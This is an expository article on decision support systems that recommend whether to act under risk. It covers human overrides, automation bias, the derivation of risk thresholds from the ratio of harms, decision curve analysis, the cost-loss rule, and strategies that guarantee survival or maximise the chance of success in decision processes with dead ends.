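# Decision support systems that recommend whether to act under risk, and how human overrides affect them

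## What these systems do and what counts as an override

A decision support system is a computer program that helps a person choose what to do. Some of these programs recommend, case by case, whether to act when either choice can go badly wrong. For example, a surgeon may have to decide whether to operate on a patient in pain or wait, a satellite operator whether to use fuel to move a spacecraft out of the path of debris, and a judge whether to detain a defendant before trial. A person makes the decision, sometimes against the program's recommendation.

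The phrase "decision support" covers much more than systems that recommend whether to act under risk. *GODDESS* (Pearl, Leal and Saleh, 1980) divides the field into programs that store facts about a subject and leave the user to work out a strategy, and programs that contain no subject knowledge but help users organize what they already know. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) starts from an equally broad description, repeating a 2014 list of tools that runs from alerts and reminders to treatment guidelines and patient summaries, few of which recommend whether to act.

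A recommendation, in the narrower sense, is the system's advice to act or not to act in one case. In the satellite example, "move" or "stay" is a recommendation. A program that reports a one-in-five-thousand chance of collision gives a forecast, and the operator must still decide whether the risk is high enough to justify burning fuel. A light that flashes when debris comes near is an alarm, which draws attention but doesn't indicate what to do. A program that fires the thrusters itself is an automatic controller, and nobody has the chance to disagree before it acts.

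Whether a system advises or decides depends on how people use it as well as on its software. The German company SCHUFA sells banks credit scores for their customers, and a bank employee formally grants or refuses each loan. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union nonetheless ruled that the score amounted to an automated decision. In *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a review for the French data protection authority, Barot (2024) says the court ruled this way because employees relied on the score systematically and never contested it.

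### The parts of a recommending system

In any field, such a system has six parts: evidence, a probability, a threshold, a recommendation, a person and an outcome. For a patient with stomach pain, the evidence includes the location of the pain, how long it has lasted and the patient's temperature. The program uses this evidence to estimate the probability of the feared event, such as an inflamed appendix that may burst. The risk threshold is the probability at or above which the system recommends acting. With a threshold of 30 per cent, it recommends operating on a patient at 40 per cent and waiting with a patient at 20 per cent. Some programs display neither number, and some contain them only implicitly, in rules, but advice to act always implies a judgement that the risk is high enough.

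The person then acts or holds back, and the outcome sometimes shows whether the feared event was coming. A surgeon who operates finds out whether the appendix was diseased, but a judge who detains a defendant never learns whether he would have fled.

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the feared event occurs. In 1971 a surgical unit in Leeds, England, recorded 304 emergency patients with acute abdominal pain, of whom 85 had appendicitis, a base rate of 28 per cent. A program that advised against an appendix operation every time would have been right for 72 per cent of these patients, but it would not have helped surgeons decide which of them to operate on.

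### Four results, two of them errors

If the person follows the advice, a yes-or-no decision can end in four ways.

| | The feared event was coming | The feared event was not coming |
|---|---|---|
| System recommends acting, person acts | True alarm | False alarm |
| System recommends holding back, person holds back | Missed event | Correct restraint |

When people can override the advice, a false alarm depends on what the system recommended, and a missed event on what people did. A false alarm occurs when the system recommends acting but the feared event was not going to happen. It still counts as a false alarm if a surgeon rejects the advice and spares the patient an unnecessary operation. A missed event occurs when the feared event was going to happen and nobody acted, whether the system advised waiting or the surgeon rejected its advice to operate.

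The Leeds unit ran a rare direct comparison of a program and surgeons on both kinds of error, needless operations and missed or delayed ones. Its researchers ran a diagnostic program on the 304 patients without showing the surgeons its answers. The program correctly labelled 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, but it also gave that label to six patients whose pain had no apparent cause, so following it would have meant six needless operations. The surgeons performed twenty-odd needless operations and kept six patients with appendicitis under observation for more than eight hours before operating. The trial covered one ward and was run by the program's own builders, but the gap was wide for both kinds of error.

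The two errors are seldom equally harmful. A needless operation means an anaesthetic, a scar and some days in bed. Waiting too long can be much worse. *A hybrid decision support model to discover informative knowledge* describes how some patients are not diagnosed until they have peritonitis, a dangerous infection of the lining of the abdomen, because their surgeons were waiting for more evidence. These patients die more often than those diagnosed in time. A surgeon can reasonably accept several needless operations to prevent one such case.

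Acting needlessly and failing to act may also harm different people. An untreated infection harms the patient, while a needless antibiotic usually does the patient little harm but helps breed resistant bacteria that harm others. Doctors deciding on their own lean heavily towards prescribing. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter on an early program for choosing antibiotics, cites a 1972 hospital study in which 340 of 1,035 patients received these drugs. A panel of experts judged 13 per cent of the treatment decisions rational and 66 per cent clearly irrational.

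### Overrides and their look-alikes

An override is a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation. A person can hold back when the system recommends acting, which risks missing an event, or act when the system recommends holding back, which risks a needless intervention. A hospital or court that counts only one of these has an incomplete record of its staff's overrides.

Overrides are defined without regard to whether they are good or bad. Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, uses "overreliance" for accepting a wrong recommendation and "underreliance" for rejecting a correct one. These are the usual labels in experiments, but Zhang acknowledges that they depend on how the case turned out. Two loan applicants can have identical records, and one defaults while the other pays. Following a program that is nearly always right can be sensible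 even when it is wrong. Fok and Weld, whose criticism Zhang takes up, would ask instead whether one could have expected the system to do better than the person on that decision. That is a fairer test, though Zhang notes that experimenters often have no clear way to apply it.

Several kinds of behaviour resemble overrides in the records and need separate treatment. Delay is the hardest to classify. A surgeon who is advised to operate and does so after watching the patient for two hours has followed the advice late. If he watches until the appendix bursts, he has in effect rejected it. Only a deadline separates the two, so any study of overrides has to set one, preferably before anyone sees the outcomes. The Leeds researchers counted a wait of more than eight hours as a significant delay and admitted that the figure was arbitrary.

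A user can also accept only part of a recommendation. ONCOCIN, a program at Stanford University that advised on chemotherapy from 1981, displayed a treatment plan that the physician could agree with or modify, according to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*. A physician who gives the recommended drug at a lower dose has accepted the advice to treat but changed the amount. Recording the case simply as an override would exaggerate the disagreement, and recording it simply as acceptance would hide a judgement that may have mattered.

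A person overrides a system when they consider its recommendation and decide against it. Dismissing an alert unread is not an override, though the computer's log may show the same click for both. A disagreement between a person and a program is also not an override if the person never saw the program's answer, as in the Leeds trial. Such disagreements show which of the two was right more often, but not how people respond to advice.

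### Automation bias, alert fatigue and private information

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's advice without checking it, even when the advice is wrong. For example, a driver might pass a "road closed" sign because her navigation device directs her down that road. Professionals show this bias too. Barot describes an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians chose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients. Clinicians who saw a program's recommendations did about as well as those who did not, and worse than the program alone. When the recommendation was wrong, they did worse than clinicians who saw none.

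It is less certain how much of this is due to automation. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, also in Barot's review, bad advice made doctors' diagnoses worse whether it was labelled as coming from an algorithm or a human. Perhaps people who have not yet made up their minds follow whatever advice reaches them first. Time pressure probably makes over-reliance worse, and JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* reports that the FDA warns of it especially in urgent decisions. Barot also cites forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues that show the opposite tendency. People who had watched an algorithm make mistakes turned to human forecasts instead, although these contained up to twice as many errors.

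Alert fatigue is the decline in attention to warnings when most of them prove irrelevant. It often arises because the feared event is rare, in which case even a good system can produce mostly false alarms. If the event will occur in 10 of 1,000 cases, a system that catches nine of them and wrongly recommends acting in 5 per cent of the other 990 will issue about 59 recommendations to act. About 50 of those will be false alarms. A user who sees this pattern will reasonably expect the next alarm to be false, and will sooner or later ignore a correct one.

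Private information is what the human decision maker knows about a case that the system does not. For example, a bank's software might recommend blocking a card because of a payment in Lisbon, when the clerk has just spoken to the customer and knows they are on holiday there. Private information is the best reason to allow overrides, because a person with only the same evidence as the system would have to weigh it better to improve on the recommendation.

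Some private information is private only because the designers gave users no way to enter it. MYCIN, the antibiotic program, controlled the whole exchange by asking questions and accepting short answers. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a physician who knew the crucial fact had to wait for the program to ask about it. The designers chose this approach so that the program would not have to interpret free English text.

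### From the Leeds program to language models

*Biomedical Informatics for Computer-Aided Decision Support Systems*, a survey, dates research on computer-aided diagnosis to the mid-1950s and counts the Leeds program of 1971 among the early systems in clinical use. The surgeon F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues built the program to analyse a patient's symptoms statistically. It gave the surgeon a list of possible diseases with a probability for each and left treatment decisions to him, so strictly speaking it produced forecasts rather than recommendations. Its builders compared it to a stethoscope, whose evidence a doctor is free to disregard. In a later trial, feedback from the computer also improved surgeons' unaided diagnoses. Their accuracy rose from 73 to 84 per cent over five months and slipped back after the feedback stopped.

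MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the same decade, covered more of the decision. It grew out of a plan for a program that would monitor doctors' prescriptions and warn of unsuitable antibiotics. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* recounts that the developers realised a program able to recognise a bad prescription would need to be an expert in choosing a good one, so they built one that advised on treatment. MYCIN first assessed whether to treat the patient at all, since healthy people carry bacteria too. It then identified the likely organism and recommended a drug, and it could explain its reasoning on request. Physicians never used it routinely. A consultation could take half an hour or more, part of it spent typing in laboratory results that other hospital computers already held. Its successor, ONCOCIN, took five to seven minutes and replaced a form that the physician would otherwise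 have filled in by hand.

Statistical risk scores are more modest systems, but they spread much further. The Alvarado score for appendicitis adds up points for symptoms, signs and blood counts. COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American criminal justice, uses answers about a defendant's history and circumstances to score the risk of reoffending or missing a hearing. Barot notes that judges often consult it when deciding whether to release someone before trial. These tools produce a number, so unless the institution has fixed a threshold, the judge or surgeon must choose one, and two judges may choose differently.

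Learned models, which work out how to combine the evidence by training on thousands of past cases, raised the claimed accuracy sharply. *WSES project on decision support systems based on artificial neural networks*, a review of such models in emergency surgery, cites work by Park and Kim on 801 patients. Three neural networks identified appendicitis with 97.8 to 99.8 per cent accuracy, against 72.2 per cent for the Alvarado score. These figures measure how well a model sorts patients, not what surgeons would do with its answers. Anyone can check an Alvarado score by adding it up again, but a neural network gives its user an estimate and little to judge it by, a complaint Barot makes about such systems generally.

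By 2025 and 2026, people could also put such questions to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A user can describe the case in ordinary words and include the fact that MYCIN's physicians had to withhold, provided he realises that it matters. The models reply in fluent prose, usually with reasons but often without a stated probability or threshold, so the user has to work out how certain the advice is and what level of risk it assumes is acceptable. Barot thinks it is reasonable to consult such a service about buying a property but unreasonable to let it make the decision.

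The user may also have no training in the field. A patient who asks a chatbot whether a pain in the side can wait until Monday, for example, decides alone whether to override the answer. The FDA's guidance of January 2026 explains when software that advises health professionals is not regulated as a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the guidance does not address AI or tools for consumers.

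## Setting the probability at which the system says act

A program that estimates a patient's risk of appendicitis at 15 per cent cannot recommend for or against an operation until someone has decided how much worse a burst appendix is than an unnecessary operation. The risk threshold expresses that judgement as a probability. Once the two harms have been given numbers, the threshold can be calculated with simple algebra.

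### Deriving the threshold

Call the probability of the feared event p. Let B be the gain from acting when the event is coming, compared with holding back, and let H be the cost of acting when it is not. Both must be in the same unit, such as money or days of illness. Acting has an expected gain of p × B and an expected cost of (1 − p) × H, so it is worthwhile when

p × B ≥ (1 − p) × H

Solving for p gives the threshold:

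p ≥ H / (B + H)

Suppose that a timely operation spares a patient with appendicitis nine units of harm, and that a needless operation causes one unit. The threshold for recommending an operation is then 1 / (9 + 1), or 10 per cent. If 100 patients each have a 10 per cent risk of appendicitis, operating on all of them spares ten patients nine units each and harms ninety by one unit each, so the harm prevented and the harm caused are both 90 units. At a risk of 15 per cent, operating prevents 135 units of harm and causes 85, so it is clearly better.

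Only the ratio of H to B matters. Values of 900 and 100 would also give 10 per cent, so nobody has to measure either harm on an absolute scale. The ratio varies widely between diseases. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly. But they want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

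The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this rule into medicine in a 1975 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Their model describes a fairly narrow situation. *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, a 1999 commentary by Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, lists its assumptions: the patient has one particular illness or does not, an effective treatment exists, and the doctor must decide while unsure of the diagnosis. Treatment also has side effects for the patients who need it, so B is the benefit left after subtracting them. The rule minimises average harm over many cases, which is harder to defend when a single bad outcome is irrecoverable.

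### Testing before deciding

A doctor can often order a scan before deciding whether to treat. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) adds this option by replacing the single threshold with two. If the probability of disease is below the "testing" threshold, the doctor withholds treatment without testing. If it is above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor treats without testing. Between the two, the doctor tests and follows the result.

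*Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, a set of teaching notes (Kohn, 2009), derives both thresholds by comparing expected costs. The calculation uses the test's sensitivity (Se), the share of true cases it detects; its specificity (Sp), the share of unaffected patients it correctly clears; and its cost (T), in the same unit as B and H.

| Choice | Expected cost per patient |
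|---|---|
| Hold back | p × B |
| Act | (1 − p) × H |
| Test and follow the result | p × (1 − Se) × B + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × H + T |

At the testing threshold, holding back and testing cost the same. At the test-treatment threshold, testing and acting cost the same. Solving for p in each case gives:

Testing threshold = [(1 − Sp) × H + T] / [Se × B + (1 − Sp) × H]

Test-treatment threshold = [Sp × H − T] / [(1 − Se) × B + Sp × H]

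For the same patient, with B = 9 and H = 1, suppose a test has 90 per cent sensitivity and 80 per cent specificity and adds a loss of 0.1. The testing threshold is 0.3 / 8.3, or about 3.6 per cent, and the test-treatment threshold is 0.7 / 1.7, or about 41 per cent. Testing is the best choice at any probability between the two. It helps most at 10 per cent, where the expected loss is 0.9 for either acting or holding back and 0.37 for testing.

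A test is worth ordering only if its result could change the decision. At a risk of 1 per cent, even a positive result would leave this patient below the 10 per cent threshold for surgery. The cost of the test further narrows the range of risks at which it is worth ordering, at both ends. At a cost of 0.63, the test is not worth ordering at any risk.

The equations also treat every test result as yes or no, although many tests return a number. Mungan points out in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Calculations that fix the cut-off in advance therefore recommend too little testing.

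### Waiting as a third recommendation

Waiting often provides useful information. A surgeon who watches a patient for two hours learns whether the fever rises, and a satellite operator who waits for the next tracking data gets a better estimate of the debris's path. A system that can only recommend acting or holding back has to make the same recommendation for a patient who should go home and one who should stay for another examination. "Wait for more data" should therefore be a third recommendation, with its own range of probabilities.

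The equations above assume that acting after the test does as much good as acting at once. If the delay removes a third of B in patients who have appendicitis, the range in which testing is best shrinks from 3.6–41 per cent to about 5.4–16 per cent. A patient with a 30 per cent risk should then go straight to surgery, although a faster test would have been worth waiting for. If the delay removes about two-thirds of B, testing is never the best choice and the single threshold of 10 per cent applies again.

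Advice to wait should therefore include a time limit and instructions for when it expires. If no new evidence has arrived by then, a patient at 7 per cent is below the threshold for surgery and a patient at 30 per cent is above it.

Doctors' own thresholds also fall when a patient is in danger. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews a study by Boyles and colleagues in which respondents chose whether to test, treat or do neither for hypothetical HIV patients with possible tuberculosis. Their answers implied a treatment threshold of 79.6 per cent for a stable patient in hospital and 3.4 per cent for an unstable one. With a rapid genetic test available, the calculated range for testing was 8.2 to 97 per cent for stable patients and 0.08 to 23 per cent for unstable ones. An unstable patient has less time and more to lose from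 going untreated, and these figures do not separate the two effects.

### Net benefit and decision curves

A threshold also provides a way to score a system. Plain accuracy counts a missed event and a false alarm as equally bad. Net benefit instead takes the true alarms and subtracts the false alarms, weighted by the odds of the threshold. With n cases and a threshold of t, the formula, as *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives it, is:

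Net benefit = (true alarms / n) − (false alarms / n) × t / (1 − t)

The weight t / (1 − t) equals H/B. At a threshold of 10 per cent the weight is one-ninth, so the harm from nine false alarms equals the benefit from one true alarm.

The system in the earlier example catches nine of the ten events in 1,000 cases and gives about 50 false alarms. At a threshold of 10 per cent, where nine false alarms cancel one true alarm, its net benefit is 0.009 − 0.050 / 9, or about 0.003. At 20 per cent, where four false alarms cancel one true alarm, it is 0.009 − 0.050 / 4, or about −0.004. Never acting has a net benefit of zero, so following the alarms is better than never acting for someone who considers a missed event nine times as bad as a false alarm, but worse for someone who considers it four times as bad. Both figures assume that people follow every recommendation.

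*Decision curve analysis* (2006), by Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin, introduced the method of plotting net benefit over a range of thresholds. Its example was surgery for prostate cancer, which sometimes spreads to the seminal vesicles, two glands beside the prostate. As *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve* explains, a pathologist can confirm the spread only after the surgeon has decided whether to remove these glands. Leaving their tips in place helps preserve bladder control, but the cancer may return if it has reached them. The curves showed at which thresholds each prediction model was useful and which model was best.

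*Comparison of different thresholds of PSA density for risk stratification* reports such curves for prostate biopsies. Radiologists score each scan, with a higher score meaning more suspicion of cancer. PSA density is the level of a blood marker divided by the size of the prostate. The table gives the net benefit of biopsying everyone and of three stricter rules, with 0.10 as the cutoff for a high PSA density.

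| Threshold | Biopsy everyone | From score 3 | From score 4 | From score 4 with high PSA density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.376 | 0.385 | 0.377 | 0.356 |
| 20% | 0.298 | 0.339 | 0.341 | 0.335 |
| 30% | 0.198 | 0.279 | 0.295 | 0.307 |
| 40% | 0.065 | 0.200 | 0.233 | 0.271 |

The best rule for a patient is the one with the highest value in the row for his threshold. For a man who would accept a biopsy at a 10 per cent risk, that is the rule that starts at score 3, but it beats biopsying everyone by only 0.009. This difference is equivalent to finding nine more cancers per 1,000 men with no extra needless biopsies, and it might not recur in another group of patients. For a man with a threshold of 40 per cent, the strictest rule beats biopsying everyone by 0.206, which is equivalent to avoiding about 309 needless biopsies per 1,000 men without missing any more cancers.

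These scores depend heavily on the base rate. The figures for biopsying everyone imply that about 44 per cent of these men had significant cancer, and a clinic with fewer cases would get lower scores. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* notes that scores have no lower limit, but even a perfect model cannot score above the share of patients who have the disease.

A curve can also show a net benefit when the threshold leaves out a harm. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a program that predicts deaths among intensive care patients with brain injuries and illnesses. Its curve suggested a net benefit, yet nearly 70 per cent of the patients the program classed as high-risk survived to leave hospital. A false prediction of death could lead doctors to give up on a patient too early, a harm the curve did not include.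 The paper therefore advises against using its threshold to limit or withdraw treatment.

### The cost-loss rule in weather forecasting

Weather forecasters derived the same threshold differently. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces their version to the early twentieth century. A user pays a cost C for protection whenever they act, and suffers a loss L if they don't act and bad weather comes. They should act when the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L. Since protection costs C whether or not the weather turns bad, H equals C and B equals L − C, so H / (B + H) equals C/L.

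The ratios that Richardson collects are low, including 0.125 for gritting winter roads, 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft. A council with the road-gritting ratio should send out its lorries at a 13 per cent chance of ice, even though ice will not form on most nights with that forecast.

Richardson also shows why one threshold works badly for users with different ratios. In five-day rain forecasts for the northern hemisphere in the winter of 2001–02, a single yes-or-no forecast gave users with a ratio near 0.3 up to 40 per cent of the savings possible with perfect forecasts. It saved nothing for users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users, provided each user acted when the probability reached their own ratio.

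The cost-loss rule assumes that people respond to warnings. Roulston and Smith's *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* applies the rule to Aesop's shepherd boy, valuing an hour's work by six villagers at $60 and three lost sheep at $600. With these values, the boy should have called for help whenever the chance of a wolf was at least 10 per cent. Up to 90 per cent of his alarms could then have been false, but in the fable the villagers stopped coming after only a few false alarms.

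Roulston and Smith assume that fewer people respond to warnings as false alarms become more common. In their simplest model, the best probability threshold for issuing a warning rises to about 58 per cent when protection is cheap. A 2002 paper they cite reports that Britain's severe weather service used 60 per cent for early warnings, and they suggest that public disregard for warnings might justify so high a threshold. Their more realistic model weakens this argument, because raising the threshold this far cuts expected costs by less than 5 per cent when confident forecasts are rare, as they are for severe weather.

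### Finding values for B and H

One way to get the ratio is to ask for it indirectly. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (2016) suggests asking doctors the maximum number of patients they would biopsy to find one cancer. An answer of ten means nine needless biopsies for each cancer, and so a threshold of 10 per cent. Another way is to ask patients at what risk they would want a biopsy. Researchers sometimes choose thresholds on patients' behalf. *A panel of kallikrein markers can reduce unnecessary biopsy for prostate cancer* used a range of 10 to 40 per cent, partly because the researchers would have been surprised if any man wanted a biopsy at a lower risk.

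Another approach is to calculate the ratio from data on deaths and side effects. For tuberculosis, the two methods give very different thresholds. De Rooij and colleagues report that 28 health professionals in Rwanda put the threshold for treatment at 52.5 per cent when asked directly, while a calculation from published data gave 2.7 per cent. The first figure implies that a needless treatment is slightly worse than an untreated case, while the second implies that an untreated case is about 36 times as bad as a needless treatment. The gap was smaller among 242 professionals in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, at 25 per cent when asked directly and 5.9 per cent by calculation.

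Part of the gap may come from how doctors view responsibility. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that clinicians mind a death caused by unnecessary treatment more than a death from untreated disease. Including regret and cost in the Rwandan calculation raised the threshold from 2.8 to 11.9 per cent, still far below 52.5. Doctors may also be allowing for crowded clinics and scarce drugs, which the calculation leaves out. The gap does not prove the doctors wrong, but a designer who copies their stated threshold may also copy a reluctance to cause harm that their patients do not share.

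Stated thresholds are also unreliable because they do not match the thresholds at which doctors actually treat, according to evidence cited in *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations*. *The threshold model revisited* reports that few doctors use the threshold model at the bedside. A designer who wants to know what doctors consider acceptable should therefore look at their decisions as well as their answers.

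A modest error in the ratio matters less than these disagreements might suggest. The table shows how the threshold changes if someone sets H/B at half or twice its correct value.

| Correct threshold | H/B set at half its value | H/B set at twice its value |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 18.2% |
| 30% | 17.6% | 46.2% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 66.7% |

A mistaken threshold changes the advice only for patients whose risk lies between it and the correct threshold, and those close to the correct threshold lose little. With B = 9 and H = 1, wrongly holding back loses an average of 0.1 units at a risk of 11 per cent, 0.5 at 15 per cent and 8 at 90 per cent. A twofold error can still cause a lot of harm if many patients have risks between the two thresholds. The two Rwandan figures for tuberculosis differ about fortyfold in H/B, so choosing between them would change the advice for a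 great many patients.

### Whose costs count

The formula uses one B and one H, although the people affected by a decision may value its results differently. *Decision Theory in Medicine* (1978) separates individual decisions from group decisions, and assigns group decisions to fields such as welfare economics, moral philosophy and political theory. Medicine had mostly borrowed the theory of individual choice. Gouvernet and colleagues likewise find that doctors accept the method more readily for public health programmes than for individual patients, and are reluctant to let money influence treatment.

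Antibiotics show how the choice of which harms to count changes the advice. Suppose a patient gains nine units from a drug if he has a bacterial infection and loses one if he does not. His threshold is 10 per cent. If each needless course also does two units of harm to other people by breeding resistant bacteria, the harm H rises from 1 to 3 and the threshold rises to 25 per cent. At a risk of 15 per cent, the system would recommend the drug if it counted only the effects on the patient, but not if it also counted the harm to others. More accurate prediction would not settle which harms to count, since both calculations already use the same 15 per cent risk.

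A wrong decision may also harm the person who makes it. A judge can expect public criticism if a released defendant flees, but hardly any for a needless detention. If the judge counts that criticism as a loss, B goes up and the threshold for detention goes down, although nothing has changed for the defendant or the public. A hospital that fears lawsuits over missed diagnoses has a similar reason to set its threshold too low.

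When both errors would mainly harm one competent person, as with a biopsy, that person's own ratio of the two harms is the best basis for the threshold. If the errors would harm different people, setting the threshold means weighing one person's harm against another's. An institution is better placed to do this than a surgeon or judge deciding a particular case, provided it states the values it used so that others can object.

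### Fixing a threshold by policy

Many organisations use one probability threshold for everyone, as Britain's weather service did for its early warnings and satellite operators often do for collision risk. A fixed threshold is quick to apply and treats people with the same estimated risk alike. Staff don't have to work out a ratio of harms under pressure, and an auditor can check whether they followed the rule.

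The main objection to using the same threshold in every case is that H/B varies. An operation is more dangerous for a frail patient, so H is higher and the threshold should be higher too. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that the threshold for the same patient can change as their condition improves or deteriorates.

Convenience can also lead people to choose the wrong threshold. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* gives the example of two intensive-care scores that use a cut-off of 3.5 milligrams per decilitre for creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Round cut-offs are easy to remember, but patients between the round number and the best cut-off get the wrong treatment. *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?* questions how a committee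 can know from one measurement what is best for a patient it has never met. Both papers are about cut-offs for bodily measurements, not probabilities, but a committee that sets a risk threshold faces the same difficulty.

A reasonable compromise is to fix thresholds for classes of cases, such as stable and unstable patients, and to publish the ratio of harms used to set each one. Staff can then see when a case doesn't fit the assumptions. If the system's threshold is 10 per cent and a surgeon has good reason to use 25 per cent for a frail patient, he will reject its advice to operate when the predicted risk is between the two, even if he trusts its predictions. If the record shows only the override, he will seem to have doubted the prediction.

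## Choosing between guaranteed survival and the best chance of success

The threshold formula compares average harms and benefits, so a large enough benefit can justify a considerable risk of death. Some people would not accept that risk however large the benefit, and others care only about reaching a goal, so a system that advises either group needs a different rule.

Suppose a climber in a high camp can set out for the summit today or wait for better weather.

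| | Success | Safe failure | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Go | 70% | 25% | 5% |

A strategy is a plan for what to do in every situation that may arise. Let S be the probability of success under a strategy and D the probability of death. Four rules for choosing a strategy give different advice.

| Rule | Strategy it selects | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed survival | Highest S among strategies under which death cannot occur | Wait |
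| Maximum probability of success | Highest S | Go |
| Chance constraint | Highest S among strategies with D below a limit ε | Wait if ε is 1%, go if ε is 10% |
| Expected value | Highest S − L × D | Go only if L is below 6 |

The last rule counts success as 1, a safe failure as 0 and death as −L. Going scores 0.70 − 0.05L and waiting scores 0.40, so the two are equal when L is 6. A climber who sets out under this rule treats dying as less than six times as bad as reaching the summit is good. The same choice seems less reckless for a patient considering an operation that could cure a crippling disease, because death may not be much worse for him than going without the cure.

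### Taking the same risk twenty times

A 5 per cent risk of death that may seem acceptable for one climb accumulates over many. If the risks are independent, a climber who goes at every opportunity has a 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent, chance of surviving 20 climbs. The chance that 20 different climbers all come back from one climb each is the same.

A chance constraint of 10 per cent per climb would allow every one of these climbs. The limit therefore has to cover a stated period or number of decisions. To keep the total risk over 20 climbs below 5 per cent, the risk on each climb would have to stay below about 0.26 per cent. Every override that accepts a higher risk on one climb lowers the risk allowed on the others.

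Repeating the decision also changes which choice brings more success. Because a climber who dies can make no further attempts, going every time gives an average of 0.70 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95^19), or about 9.0 summits in 20 opportunities, compared with 8.0 for waiting every time. With 26 or more opportunities, waiting every time gives the higher average total.

The plan that averages the most summits mixes the two. Let V be the number of summits the climber can still expect after today if he survives. Going today is better when 0.70 + 0.95V exceeds 0.40 + V, or when V is below 6. With 20 opportunities, he should wait on the first nine and go on the last eleven. He then averages about 9.6 summits and has a 57 per cent chance of surviving.

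This calculation treats death only as the end of a climbing career. A climber who values his life for any other reason should wait longer before he starts taking the risk, or never take it. But the calculation shows that a person with many decisions ahead loses more from an irrecoverable outcome than a person making their last one.

### Two meanings of "safe"

Guaranteed survival means that no sequence of events the model allows ends in death. A weaker requirement is that death has probability zero. Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, illustrate the difference with a commuter. Cycling to work always takes him 45 minutes. The train gets him there in 37 minutes, but one time in ten it is delayed. He can then wait three minutes, after which there is again a one-in-ten chance of delay.

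A commuter who keeps waiting will catch a train with probability one, because the chance of ten delays in a row is one in ten billion and the chance of an endless run of delays is zero. But an endless run is still possible in the model, so no arrival time is guaranteed. Cycling always gets him to work within 45 minutes.

The two requirements are usually equivalent for avoiding a fatal accident. If the model has a finite list of situations, any path to the accident has a finite number of steps, each with a probability above zero, so the whole path also has a probability above zero. The requirements differ when safety depends on something that must happen eventually, such as a rescue. A stranded party with unlimited food may be rescued with probability one, even though there is no date by which rescue is certain. If the party has food for only ten days, it is not safe in either sense.

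A program can find the strategies that guarantee survival by elimination:

1. Mark every situation in which the irrecoverable outcome has occurred.
2. Strike out every action that could lead to a marked situation, however improbable that is.
3. Mark every situation that has no actions left.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until nothing changes.

In any situation that remains unmarked, the person has at least one action that leads only to other unmarked situations. For the climber in the high camp, the program removes "go" and leaves "wait". It uses only the list of possible outcomes, not their probabilities.

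### Finding the best chance when there are dead ends

Most risky undertakings involve a series of choices, which researchers often describe as a Markov decision process. This model lists the possible states, the actions available in each and the probability of each next state. In the standard version with a goal, the task is to find the most efficient way to reach the goal, assuming that some strategy is certain to reach it from every state.

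*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) drops the assumption that some strategy is certain to reach the goal. A dead end is a state from which no strategy can reach the goal. One of the paper's examples is an ascent of Everest, where every route carries some risk of death. If death has an infinite cost, every strategy has an infinite expected cost, so expected cost can't be used to choose between them. The paper proposes choosing the strategy with the highest probability of reaching the goal.

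Let P(s) be the highest probability of reaching the goal from state s. It is 1 at the goal. Elsewhere it satisfies

P(s) = max over actions a of Σ T(s, a, s′) × P(s′)

where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum covers every possible next state. Value iteration solves the equation by starting with a guess for every state and applying the formula repeatedly.

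Suppose a climber at base camp can choose between two routes. The direct route reaches the summit 75 per cent of the time and otherwise ends in a dead end. The other route goes through a high camp, which he reaches 90 per cent of the time. Each attempt from the high camp has a 60 per cent chance of reaching the summit, a 30 per cent chance of returning him to the high camp and a 10 per cent chance of a dead end. The table starts with a guess of zero for every position except the summit.

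| Sweep | Chance from high camp | Chance from base, direct | Chance from base, through high camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.750 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.780 | 0.750 | 0.540 |
| 3 | 0.834 | 0.750 | 0.702 |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.750 | 0.751 |
| Limit | 0.857 | 0.750 | 0.771 |

A program that stopped after three sweeps would recommend the direct route. From the fourth sweep on, the value of repeated attempts makes the high camp the better choice.

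Value iteration can also converge to a wrong answer. Suppose the climber may stay at base camp as long as he likes, and the program starts with a guess of 1 everywhere. Staying leads back to base camp, whose value is 1, so the formula keeps returning 1 and the program reports that a climber who never leaves is certain to succeed. Kolobov and colleagues correct this by having the program find and remove such loops.

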